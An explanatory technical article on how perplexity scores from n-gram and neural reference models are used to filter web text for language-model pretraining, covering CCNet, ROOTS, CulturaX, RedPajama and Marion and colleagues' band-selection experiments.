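# Perplexity-Based Filtering of Pretraining Text and How It Fails

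## What perplexity measures and why it is used to choose training text

Perplexity-based filtering is a way of choosing the text used to train a large language model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities in one number per passage, which is lower when the model gave higher probability to the words that actually came next. Engineers use such a model to compute the perplexity of every document in a large collection, then keep or discard each document based on that number.

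The filtering happens before pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. Developers start with random parameters and adjust them on one passage after another so that the model gives more probability to each word that follows. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pretraining used over 90% of all the computation for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Nobody labels the text or sets the model a task at this stage, so what the model learns depends on what the text contains.

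Most of that text comes from the web, much of it from Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation that publishes a new snapshot of the web roughly every month. The November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. About three quarters of the tokens in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix came from Common Crawl.

### From web crawl to training corpus

Little of a crawled page is prose. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 84.78 tebibytes of compressed page files and 5.84 tebibytes of compressed plain text extracted from them, about 7% as much. Developers turn this material into a corpus in five steps.

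Text extraction strips out markup, scripts and menus. Language identification assigns each document a language, usually with a small classifier, and developers drop the languages they do not want. Deduplication removes copies. Heuristic filters apply hand-written rules, such as a minimum length or a limit on the share of symbols or repeated lines. Finally, a model computes a quality score for each remaining document, and perplexity is one candidate for that score.

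Extraction always comes first and quality scoring usually comes last, partly because scoring can take a lot of compute. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025), perplexity filtering of a 6-billion-token corpus took 216 GPU-hours. The order of the middle steps varies. The Olmo 3 developers applied their rules and the language check together, then deduplicated, and their counts show how much text these steps removed before any quality scoring.

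| Step in the Olmo 3 web pipeline | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Markup and page code | 252.6 billion |
| Heuristic filters and language identification | Spam, very short or very long pages, heavy internal repetition, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical documents | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies that differ only in, say, a header | 9.8 billion |
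| Substring deduplication | Passages of 500 bytes or more that recur | 9.7 billion |

Deduplication targets text copied across documents and is easy to confuse with the removal of repetitive pages. Web copies arise when a crawler visits the same site again, when several sites post the same article, and when thousands of pages carry the same footer. Exact deduplication computes a short code (a hash) from each document's text and keeps one document per code. Near-duplicate removal commonly relies on MinHash, which gives similar documents similar fingerprints. Because both methods compare documents with one another, a page that repeats one line two hundred times can pass both if no other document resembles it, which leaves it to the heuristic filters.

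Duplicated text can also cause errors in the other steps. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), a pipeline that scores web pages by their likeness to Wikipedia, removed duplicates before identifying languages. Duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a snapshot, and much of that was English boilerplate, such as cookie warnings, on pages in other languages. After the boilerplate was removed, the classifier assigned many more documents to smaller languages.

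Recent pipelines often use trained classifiers to score quality. The Olmo 3 developers trained a small one to separate chosen examples, including chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, from ordinary web text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar sequence of extraction, rules, deduplication and scoring, in which fine-tuned language models grade each document on properties such as factual accuracy and information density. Perplexity is a cruder quality score that requires no graded examples.

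Discarding this much text makes sense when a developer has only enough computation to train on a fraction of the web. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open dataset, keeps about 1% of the Common Crawl text it started from. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested what happens when more computation is available. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of raw Common Crawl, then trained models of several sizes on the raw sample and on each version for increasing lengths of time. For models of 330 million parameters and up, training on the unfiltered sample eventually gave lower error on held-out text than training on any of the filtered versions. None of the five used a perplexity filter, but the result is relevant to any filter because the benefit of filtering depends on how much computation is available for training.

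### The formula and a four-token example

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a document, the model supplies a probability given all the tokens before it. The negative log-likelihood of a token is minus the logarithm of that probability. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and the cost climbs as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cost:

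PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this form to score pretraining text. The model that computes the scores is called the reference model, to distinguish it from the model later trained on the selected text.

Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling" and suppose that each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented for the purpose.

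| Token | Probability given the earlier tokens | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| kettle | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| is | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| boiling | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The negative log probabilities add up to 9.210. Dividing by four gives 2.303, and the exponential of that is 10, which is the sentence's perplexity.

Multiplying the four probabilities leads to the same answer. The product, 0.0001, is the probability of the whole sentence; its inverse is 10,000, and the fourth root of 10,000 is 10. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define perplexity this way, as inverse probability normalised by length. Without the normalisation, every long document would look improbable simply because it has more probabilities to multiply.

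They also interpret perplexity as the effective number of choices the model faces at each step. Their example is a language of three colour words and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on this text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89, so it is in effect choosing among fewer than two words, although the vocabulary still has three. By the same reading, predicting the kettle sentence was as hard as choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

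*Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) defines perplexity as 2, rather than *e*, raised to the average negative log-probability per token. This gives the same perplexity if the logarithms are also base 2. With natural logarithms, the kettle sentence would score 4.9 instead of 10. This mistake would not change the ranking of documents, because a higher average still gives a higher score, but it would make any fixed cut-off wrong.

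Perplexity was first used to compare language models, but filtering uses it to compare documents. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored each on the same 1.5 million held-out words. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word 170, and the one that used the previous two words 109. Because the text was the same each time, the differences reflected the models. A filter scores different documents with the same model, so the differences reflect the documents. A document's perplexity still depends on which model scored it.

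### Two consequences of averaging over tokens

Because perplexity averages over tokens, a page can score low even when part of it is corrupted. For example, a page of 100 tokens might contain 90 from a standard cookie notice, each given a probability of 0.9 by the reference model, and ten corrupted characters, each given a probability of 0.0001. The ten have a perplexity of 10,000 on their own, but the whole page scores about 2.8, well below the perfectly good sentence about the kettle. If the notice were 990 tokens long, the same corruption would leave the page with a score of about 1.2. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a general version of this for models under evaluation, showing that a model can make confident mistakes on an input while the logarithm of its perplexity there comes arbitrarily close to zero.

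Short texts have the opposite problem, because a single token can dominate the perplexity. Replacing "kettle" with a rare surname to which the model gives a probability of one in a million, while leaving the other three probabilities unchanged, raises the perplexity from 10 to 100. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) finds this pattern in source code, where a few extreme tokens dominate the scores. Some mark places of real uncertainty, while others may just be rare.

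A perplexity score depends on the stretch of text it is computed over. Wenzek and colleagues compute perplexity paragraph by paragraph. Marion and colleagues join all their documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one score can average the end of one page with the start of the next.

Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a different tokenizer splits "kettle" into "ket" and "tle", and "boiling" into "boil" and "ing", while the model using it gives the whole sentence the same probability as before, 0.0001. The sentence now has six tokens instead of four, so its perplexity falls from 10 to 4.6. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that both the number of tokens per document and the average difficulty of predicting a token vary with the tokenizer.

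Vocabulary size also affects perplexity. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers models that have learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over all possible tokens. The average loss per token is then the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so the perplexity equals the vocabulary size. Such a model would have a perplexity of 1,000 with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and 50,000 with a vocabulary of 50,000.

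The usual remedy is to divide the total loss in bits by the number of bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer. The kettle sentence scores 0.63 bits per byte under both splits. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict many kinds of text, recommends either using this measure or comparing models that share a vocabulary. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte still favours some vocabulary sizes when the models are untrained. On English web text the best score goes to a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and the best-scoring size ranges from 504 for Hindi to 117,000 for Russian.

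Perplexity scores from a single reference model and tokenizer can rank the documents of a corpus against each other. A cut-off that worked with one reference model, such as 500, does not carry over to another, which is a good reason to set cut-offs as percentiles of the corpus being filtered.

### Predictable text and informative text

Perplexity is used as a filter because a language model trained on well-edited text gives high probability to correct spelling, ordinary grammar and words that belong together. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a sentence that begins "all of a sudden I notice three guys"; the same words in scrambled order get a much lower probability. If scrambling a sentence with a perplexity of 10 lowered the probability of every token to 0.001, its perplexity would rise to 1,000. Broken encodings, text from a failed scan and strings of random letters should have even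 higher perplexity. The score can therefore rank billions of documents from fluent to garbled without human ratings. Hand-written rules cannot do that because, as Marion and colleagues point out, they eliminate some noise but do not measure the quality of an individual example.

The main weakness of perplexity filtering is its assumption that predictable text is good training text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicted a document's wording, not whether another model would learn anything from the document. A cookie notice is grammatical and correctly spelled, so it can score well even though a model has nothing left to learn from it after the first few thousand copies. Repetition lowers the score further because of how models use context. Useful text can also have high perplexity. Wenzek and colleagues found that keyword lists got high perplexity, as they had hoped, but so did chatty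 blog comments and jargon-filled specialist forums, which were valid text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's. Perplexity also tracks truth only by accident, since a fluent falsehood can be as easy to predict as a fluent fact.

A model improves by reducing its prediction errors, so it learns little from text it already predicts almost perfectly. Random letters produce large errors, but these never shrink much because there is no pattern to learn. Useful text produces substantial errors that training can reduce. Perplexity measures only the size of the error for one reference model at one moment, not whether training can reduce it.

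Seo and colleagues argue that a reference model's perplexity scores are least reliable on out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike the model's training data, and that using a small reference model to save money may make this worse. Noisy text is often out-of-distribution.

Engineers use two families of perplexity filters. In the first, they train the reference model on a corpus they already consider good, such as Wikipedia, and treat low perplexity as a sign that a text resembles it. In the second, they train the reference model on a sample of the corpus they want to filter, treat perplexity as a measure of difficulty, and run experiments to decide which range to keep, often the middle one.

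## Scoring web pages against Wikipedia with an n-gram model

Many filters that score text by its likeness to a trusted corpus descend from CCNet, a pipeline that Wenzek and colleagues built at Facebook AI in 2019. They wanted large amounts of usable text in many languages, including those whose Wikipedia is too small to train on. Much of the text in Common Crawl was junk, so they sorted each language's pages by their likeness to the Wikipedia in that language.

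### From snapshot to head, middle and tail

CCNet handles one Common Crawl snapshot at a time. The February 2019 snapshot contained 24 terabytes of plain text, which the developers divided into 1,600 files.

The pipeline first deduplicates paragraphs rather than whole pages. It lower-cases each paragraph, replaces numbers with a placeholder, strips punctuation and accents, and computes a 64-bit hash of the result. Two cookie notices that differ only in a date get the same hash, and the pipeline keeps one of them. Comparing hashes across more files catches more copies but needs more memory. When Wenzek and colleagues compared paragraphs within a single file, 42% of the characters remained; across 100 files, 28% did. They chose blocks of 50 files, whose 1.5 billion distinct hashes fit in 40 gigabytes of memory. A common paragraph can still appear 32 times in the snapshot, once per block.

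Next, a classifier gives each page a score between 0 and 1 for each of 176 languages. The pipeline files the page under the highest-scoring language if that score is above 0.5, and discards the page otherwise.

For each of 48 languages, Wenzek and colleagues trained a tokenizer and a 5-gram KenLM model on Wikipedia. In its last step, the pipeline computes each page's perplexity under the model for its language. It then splits each language's pages into three equal parts by perplexity: head (lowest), middle, and tail (highest).

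The run took about nine hours on 5,000 processor cores and produced 1.5 billion documents in 174 languages. Computing the language model's probabilities took only 13% of the time in the main pass, less than half as long as splitting the text into tokens. Other developers copied the method largely because it needed so little compute.

### How a 5-gram model assigns a probability

A 5-gram model is essentially a table of counts. KenLM records how often each run of up to five tokens occurs in the training text. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) formally states the assumption behind such models, that the next word depends only on a fixed number of words before it. In a 5-gram model, only the previous four words affect the probability, so the model cannot detect that a line repeats one from two paragraphs back.

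Raw counts would fail on most real pages. If a page contains a five-token run that never occurs on Wikipedia, the count is zero, so the probability is zero and the perplexity of the whole page is infinite. Smoothing solves this by taking a little probability from the runs that did occur and giving it to those that did not. CCNet uses Kneser-Ney smoothing, named after Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney. In its basic form:

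p(w | c) = max(count(c, w) − d, 0) / count(c) + λ · p(w | c′)

Here w is the next token, c is the four tokens before it, and c′ is c without its earliest token. The discount d is a fixed number between 0 and 1, often about 0.75. The weight λ is the probability freed by the discounts, which equals d times the number of different tokens that followed c, divided by count(c).

Suppose "the kettle is now" occurs 20 times in the training text, followed by "boiling" 8 times, "empty" 7 times and "cold" 5 times. With d at 0.75, the first term for "boiling" is 7.25/20, or 0.3625. Three different words followed the context, so λ is 0.75 × 3/20, or 0.1125. If the model gives "boiling" a probability of 0.2 after the shorter context "kettle is now", the total is 0.3625 + 0.1125 × 0.2, or 0.385. "Whistling" never followed the longer context, so its first term is zero. If its probability after the shorter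 context is 0.02, it still gets a nonzero total of 0.1125 × 0.02, or 0.00225.

When the four-token context itself never occurred, the model uses only the last three tokens, then two, then one. For these shorter contexts, Kneser-Ney smoothing counts how many different words came before a run of tokens, not how many times the run occurred. "Aires" is fairly common on Wikipedia, but it nearly always follows "Buenos", so the model gives it a low probability after anything else.

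A page gets a low perplexity when many of its four- and five-token sequences also occur on Wikipedia. Its perplexity rises each time the model falls back on shorter sequences.

### The evidence for the score

Wenzek and colleagues tested the score by training word vectors, which represent each word as a list of 300 numbers, on the head, middle and tail separately. They then gave the vectors analogy questions, such as which word relates to Poland as Paris relates to France. The results, in percent correct:

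| Part of the corpus | English, all questions | English, meaning | English, grammar | Polish, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.9 | 81.2 | 75.3 | 65.3 |
| Middle | 74.2 | 79.0 | 70.4 | 62.8 |
| Tail | 62.0 | 68.1 | 57.3 | 59.9 |

The order is what they had hoped for. In English, though, most of the gap is between the middle and the tail, which suggests that the score is better at finding bad pages than at telling good pages from decent ones. The test also favors the filter, because many standard analogy questions are about capitals and currencies, and pages that resemble an encyclopedia are a good place to learn those.

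They also trained BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, on the head of the corpus and compared it with BERT trained on Wikipedia, using XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. The models trained on web text scored 3.3 points higher on average, mostly because they had more text. The largest gain, 7 points, was in Urdu, where Wikipedia supplied 106M of text and the head up to 2.2G. In English, where the amounts were similar, the gain was 2.2 points. Neither experiment included a model trained on all the pages, so neither shows that dropping the tail is better than keeping it.

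Wenzek and colleagues found valid blog comments and specialist forums in the tail, so they deleted nothing based on the score. They published the head, middle and tail labels and let users of the data choose what to keep.

### Why each language has its own cut-off

Perplexities vary more widely in some languages than in others. Wenzek and colleagues suspect that this is due to the size of each Wikipedia rather than the quality of the web pages. They trained their English model on 534M of text and their Gujarati model on only 12M. A model trained on so little text has to fall back on short contexts even for ordinary sentences, which makes its probabilities less accurate. Each language also has its own tokenizer, which affects the score too. A cut-off that isolates strange pages in English could easily throw out normal pages in Gujarati.

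Splitting each language into thirds avoids this problem, but the tail then contains a third of every language's pages, whether that language's web text is mostly clean or mostly spam.

### What later corpora did with the score

The developers who adopted CCNet's score mostly did delete pages with it, and they disagreed about where to cut.

Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, describe the training data for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model. About 38% of it came from OSCAR, an existing extraction of Common Crawl. The team trained KenLM models on the openings of Wikipedia articles and asked native speakers of 13 languages to choose a maximum perplexity for each language, using a tool that showed the effect of every setting. They kept the cut-offs light to keep the corpus from becoming too much like Wikipedia. Perplexity was one of several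 filters, which together removed 17.2% of the English documents, 5.2% of the Basque and 48.8% of the Bengali. The code for the tool, from Hugging Face, sets no minimum perplexity, so separate limits on repeated characters and words have to catch pages with suspiciously low perplexity.

Choosing cut-offs by hand does not scale well. For *CulturaX*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted to clean 167 languages and could not find experienced native speakers for all of them. They also found that some ROOTS thresholds, which native speakers had chosen after looking at only a few thousand documents per language, lay almost outside the range of values in the full data and so removed almost nothing. Instead, they computed the distribution of scores in each language and removed every page above the 90th percentile. They had compared cut-offs from the 75th to the 95th percentile on a sample of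 languages and judged that the 90th gave the cleanest text. They applied the same percentile rule to eleven other measures, such as page length and the share of special characters, and the twelve filters together removed about 38% of the documents.

A percentile cut-off can also be computed from clean text rather than from the text being filtered. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024), a project for Indian languages, trained its KenLM models on 200,000 documents per language from a collection that its developers had already verified. It then scored another 100,000 verified documents, set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of those scores, and applied it to CulturaX and another web corpus. This cut-off would reject a fifth of the verified text. The share of web text it rejects depends on how closely that text resembles the verified collection, whereas the CulturaX rule always removes a tenth of the text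 in each language.

Mathematical text poses a different problem because equations look little like encyclopedia prose. Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) built *OpenWebMath* with a perplexity filter between language identification and a classifier that recognizes mathematical content. They tuned the whole pipeline to lose as few relevant pages as possible and accepted that it would keep some good pages without any mathematics. The corpus has 14.7 billion tokens.

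The score can also be used without a hard cut-off. *BERTIN* (2022) describes a Spanish language model whose training pages were sampled at random, with a higher chance of selection for pages in the middle two quarters of the perplexity distribution.

Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, describe two corpora that use CCNet's labels differently. RedPajama-V1 reconstructs the training data of Meta's original LLaMA model. For its Common Crawl portion, they dropped the pages CCNet had labeled "tail", then trained a classifier on pages that Wikipedia cites and removed any page it scored below 0.25. For RedPajama-V2, they kept all the pages and published the labels.

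By CCNet's definition, the tail should contain a third of the documents, but in RedPajama-V2 it contains 80.5 billion of 113.3 billion, or 71%. The share is between 67% and 72% in each of the corpus's five languages. The most likely explanation is that the pipeline applied cut-offs that Wenzek and colleagues had computed on their own data, and that these cut-offs do not split pages from RedPajama-V2's 84 snapshots, taken between 2014 and 2023, into equal thirds. A developer who drops the tail expecting to lose a third of the corpus would lose 59% of its tokens.

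Weber and colleagues also trained models of 468 million parameters on differently filtered versions of a 2023 snapshot. The average benchmark score was 36.4 with no filtering and 37.6 with near-duplicate removal and the full Gopher rules, which are hand-written limits on things like page length and repeated phrases that DeepMind published with its Gopher model. Two recipes that combined near-duplicate removal, some of the Gopher rules and CCNet's middle part scored 37.2 and 37.5. No run used the perplexity label by itself, so its effect can't be isolated from these scores. Two further recipes, on a larger sample, kept only pages with a perplexity above 30, and so discarded the most Wikipedia-like text, which filters rarely do.

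### Training the model on harmful text instead

In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) reversed the method by training a KenLM model on adult web pages and treating low perplexity as a reason to remove a page.

They tried this after ordinary classifiers had failed. A neural classifier trained on labelled tweets scored 91% on other tweets (in macro F1, which weights both classes equally). On a gigabyte of OSCAR, it flagged 78.7% of the pages, although only 23 carried an adult label. A simpler classifier whose training data included adult web pages still flagged 65.4%.

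They trained their first reversed model on 2,634 adult pages, and its best cut-off was a perplexity of 2,906. When they trained on 23,702 pages, the best cut-off fell to 13.51 and macro F1 on the test set rose to 99%. In about 50 seconds, this model flagged 1.01% of the OSCAR gigabyte, a far more believable share.

The 99% is less impressive than it looks because the harmful and harmless test pages differed in much more than harmfulness. The harmless pages came from The Pile, a curated collection that includes Wikipedia and the Enron emails, while the harmful ones came from OSCAR. The model caught all 28 pages with an adult label in an OSCAR file that had supplied some of its training pages, but only 4 of 31 in a file that had supplied none. In the second file, it also flagged 1,225 pages without that label, which Jansen and colleagues count as newly discovered harmful text.

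They suspect that the model learned only the kinds of adult text in its training files. The cut-off of 13.51 supports this, because that perplexity is extremely low for an n-gram model. In Jurafsky and Martin's newspaper example, a model that used the previous two words had a perplexity of 109 on new text. Pages below the cut-off are probably close copies of the training pages, such as spam from the same template. A later variant scores each page with two KenLM models, one trained on good text and one on bad.

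### Which pipelines still use n-gram scores

Large English corpora have mostly replaced this method with trained quality models. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) credits such models for the benchmark gains of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, two widely used English datasets, but points out that this filtering removes 90% of the data. That leaves too little text for a 15-trillion-token training run like Llama 3.1's. The DCLM filter is a small classifier that takes little compute, so KenLM's speed is no longer much of an advantage. The recent Olmo 3 and JoyAI-LLM Flash pipelines, described earlier, also score quality with trained models.

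Other developers rely on rules. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built the main FineWeb dataset from 96 snapshots using hand-written rules and deduplication (*The FineWeb Datasets*). FineWeb-2, its multilingual successor, also uses rules, with thresholds fitted to each language. *Mangosteen* (2025), which presents a Thai corpus, adapts English rules to Thai script and uses perplexity only as a check. Its developers confirmed on a sample of 200,000 documents that removing very short pages lowered the average perplexity, then kept the word-count rule.

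N-gram scores are now used mainly outside English, where few people have graded examples for training a classifier. That may change, since *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) extends the classifier approach to many languages. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a collection of synthetic text in Indian languages, still uses a 5-gram KenLM model to check fluency. Its developers first set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of scores on clean text, as *IndicLLMSuite* did, then inspected the results and raised it for languages where it was rejecting good writing.

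CCNet's original Wikipedia models are also still in use. The developers of Lucie, an open multilingual model, used them to find badly scanned documents, where character recognition errors produce sequences that Wikipedia never contains. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that they set a maximum perplexity by hand for each scanned corpus. In a later version, they split these documents into chunks and kept French chunks with a perplexity between 10 and 1,000. Perplexity is well suited to finding scanning errors because they damage a text's spelling whatever its subject or style.

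Data-Juicer, an open toolkit for cleaning training data, also includes a KenLM filter. *data_juicer.ops.filter.perplexity_filter module* gives a default perplexity range of 0 to 1,500. This may not be comparable to Lucie's limit of 1,000, because Data-Juicer computes perplexity per character by default. The ROOTS code divides by the number of tokens plus one for each line, and the formula in *BERTIN* divides by the number of lines. Even with the same reference model, a cut-off from one of these projects would remove different pages in another.

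## Scoring with a neural model and choosing which band to keep

An n-gram filter compares each page with a corpus that its developers trust, and most such filters discard the pages with the highest perplexity. In 2023, Marion and colleagues replaced the n-gram model with neural language models, most of them trained on web text like the corpus being filtered. They also tested the assumption that low perplexity is good by training separate models on the bottom, middle and top of the perplexity ranking. The lowest-perplexity part was the worst to keep.

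### The procedure

Ankner and colleagues, who built on this study, give the method as pseudocode. In words, it runs as follows.

1. Split the corpus at random into two parts, one for the reference model and one for the final model.
2. Train the reference model on its part by ordinary next-token prediction. A developer who borrows an existing model can skip these first two steps.
3. Cut the other part into sequences and compute the perplexity of each under the reference model.
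4. Sort the sequences by perplexity and turn each score into a percentile.
5. Choose a selection rate and a band, and discard every sequence outside the band.
6. Train the final model on what is left, starting from random parameters.

Without the split, the reference model would score its own training text, and some sequences would get low perplexity only because the model had memorized them.

The low band starts at the bottom of the ranking, the high band ends at the top, and the middle band is centered on the median. The percentiles each one keeps depend on the selection rate:

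| Selection rate | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0–10 | 45–55 | 90–100 |
| 30% | 0–30 | 35–65 | 70–100 |
| 50% | 0–50 | 25–75 | 50–100 |
| 70% | 0–70 | 15–85 | 30–100 |

At a selection rate of 70%, all three bands include the text between the 30th and 70th percentiles, which makes up more than half of each band. The bands should therefore differ less as the selection rate rises.

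Step 3 takes a lot of compute because the reference model has to process every sequence in the corpus. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, argue that this is tolerable because developers can reuse one set of scores for many training runs. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), which applies Marion and colleagues' score to models of genetic sequences, avoids the separate scoring pass by having the final model score its own data while it trains. Training already produces the loss for each sequence, so calculating perplexity takes almost no extra compute. At the end of each pass over the data, the training program permanently drops every sequence whose perplexity is at or below a threshold.

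### Difficulty and resemblance

CCNet's Wikipedia models gave high perplexity to chatty blog comments. A random sample of the web contains many such comments, so a model trained on one should give a new comment an ordinary score. Its extreme scores go to text that is unusually easy or hard to predict by the standards of the web. Ankner and colleagues describe n-gram perplexity as an estimate of whether a text belongs with the curated corpus, and their own score as closer to an estimate of the text's difficulty.

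Neural models also use far more context than a 5-gram model, which uses only the previous four tokens. The models in Marion and colleagues' study could use everything earlier in a 2,048-token sequence. This difference in context is why repeated text affects the two kinds of score so differently.

The low band is the obvious choice if the score measures resemblance to good text, but the choice is much less clear if it measures difficulty, because a model may learn little from either the easiest or the hardest text. Marion and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers, which found that it was best to keep the hardest examples when data was abundant and the easiest when it was scarce. That result doesn't show which band is best for a web corpus, so they tried the low, middle and high bands.

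Sachdeva and colleagues note that perplexity filters are strongly biased toward the kind of text the scoring model was trained on. A legal judgment may have high perplexity under a model trained on few of them and low perplexity under one trained on thousands.

### What Marion and colleagues tested

Their corpus was a random sample of 7.6 billion tokens from the May 2022 Common Crawl snapshot. Before scoring it, they used heuristic filters to remove explicit or toxic text and documents that were repetitive or had too many special characters. The study therefore tests what perplexity filtering adds after heuristic cleaning. It is weak evidence about raw web text, where the low and high bands would contain much more junk.

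They compared perplexity with two other scores that need no hand-picked corpus:

- **EL2N** measures the distance between the probabilities a partly trained model gives to all possible next tokens and the correct answer, averaged over the sequence.
- **Memorization** is the share of 32 tokens that a model reproduces exactly after reading the 32 tokens before them.

They also discarded sequences at random, as a check on whether any of the scores was better than chance.

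For each score, they kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the corpus, from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking, and trained a 124-million-parameter model on the result. Every model trained on 33 billion tokens regardless of how much text the filter kept, so filtering saved no computation in these experiments. Training on 33 billion tokens meant about 4.4 passes over the full corpus, almost nine over half of it, and about 44 over a tenth of it. The experiments tested whether more passes over a smaller selection could beat training on the full corpus.

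Marion and colleagues measured success by perplexity on 266 million held-out tokens from the same snapshot. When they also used perplexity to score the training text, keeping the low band worked worst and keeping the middle band worked best. With scores from their largest reference model, training on the middle 50% lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Keeping the middle 70% did worse than either. They saw a similar pattern with EL2N, and they attribute the pattern to the wider band taking in more easy text.

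These gains are small: an improvement of 0.97% would take a perplexity of 20 down to 19.8. The result was surprising mainly because training on half the corpus, or even less than a third, was enough to match training on all of it. Filtering by the other two scores did not match the full corpus. At a selection rate of 50%, the best model filtered by perplexity was 1.33% better than the best EL2N model and 1.77% better than the best memorization model. Neither of those scores did much better than discarding text at random, although both took more computation than perplexity.

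Marion and colleagues then repeated the best setup with models of 1.5 billion parameters. They report training on 7.6 billion tokens, a single pass over the corpus, although the batch size and number of steps they give come to about twice that. The best filtered model had a test perplexity 1.5% lower than the unfiltered one, but some models trained on randomly chosen subsets also beat the unfiltered model. A random subset is no cleaner than the corpus it comes from, so part of the 1.5% probably has nothing to do with the ranking. The comparison with random subsets is more informative, and the perplexity filter beat random selection at every selection rate.

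They also fine-tuned some of the smaller models on six classification tasks, where no single filter came out ahead on all of them.

### What the bands contained

Marion and colleagues print a few excerpts from the lowest, middle and highest tenth of the corpus under different reference models. With the largest reference model, all three excerpts from the lowest tenth are website terms and conditions, two of them about the license a user grants when posting content. The excerpts from the middle tenth are a description of a heritage building in Newfoundland, a manual for an emissions monitor and a sales page for hammer mills. Those from the highest tenth are a bookseller's notes on postage, a shop's returns policy and a news report about unpaid wages at a music park.

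The excerpts from the top are readable, probably because the rules had already removed most garbled pages. It is less clear why the hammer mill excerpt should be better training text than the news report.

One excerpt from a different ranking apparently contains parts of two pages, since it moves from 3D printing services to Apple's A15 processor without a break. The tokens just after such a join are hard to predict, so they raise the score of the whole sequence even though both pages may be fine.

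### The effect of the reference model

Marion and colleagues used reference models of 124 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. As the reference model got larger, the middle and high bands became better training data and the low band became worse. A larger model seems to be better at identifying text that a model would learn little from.

The difference was large enough to determine whether filtering helped at all. The best model trained on data selected by the 52-billion-parameter reference model had a test perplexity 2.2% lower than the best one trained on data selected by the 124-million-parameter reference model. The larger reference model's gain over no filtering was only 0.97%, so perplexity with the smaller one's best selection must have been roughly 1.2% higher than with the full corpus.

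The reference models differed in training data as well as size. The three larger ones were finished models from Cohere, trained on much bigger web datasets. The small ones were trained on a few billion tokens of Common Crawl or on Wikipedia. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having more parameters from the effect of training on more text.

Sachdeva and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of model size. They scored C4, a cleaned web corpus, with five versions of Google's T5 model, which ranged from 60 million to about 11 billion parameters and had all originally been trained on C4. Larger scoring models showed no clear advantage for perplexity filtering. However, the study's filter favored low-perplexity text, and Marion and colleagues had found that larger reference models make the low band worse. The two results are compatible if a larger model ranks text more accurately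 and the low band is the wrong part to keep.

Ankner and colleagues found that a 125-million-parameter reference model was good enough to select data for a 3-billion-parameter model, judged by downstream benchmarks. *ScalingFilter* (2024) argues against relying on the absolute perplexity from a single model, and instead estimates quality from how much lower the loss on a text is for a larger model than for a smaller one.

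Marion and colleagues also compared two 124-million-parameter reference models that they trained on different data, one on Common Crawl and the other on English Wikipedia. (They report using 5.3 million tokens of Wikipedia data, about a thousandth of English Wikipedia, so "million" may be a misprint for "billion".) The Wikipedia-trained model produced better rankings for both the middle and the high band. Its best selection beat the best one from the Common Crawl model by 0.69%.

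The printed excerpts suggest a reason. In the highest tenth under the Wikipedia-trained model, one excerpt is mangled text about online casinos and another includes a string of badly translated customer reviews. Under the Common Crawl model, the highest tenth contains a chatty piece about school librarians and a newspaper-style column about Reno. Web spam is fairly predictable to a model trained on a lot of it, but not to one trained only on an encyclopedia. The Wikipedia-trained model may therefore be better at giving real junk the highest perplexity, so that keeping the middle band removes it. This is a guess, since there are only three excerpts from each tenth.

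The Wikipedia-trained model's score again largely measures resemblance to Wikipedia, yet the best selection was still the middle 70%. That selection drops the most Wikipedia-like 15% of the corpus, whereas a developer who keeps CCNet's head keeps the most Wikipedia-like text.

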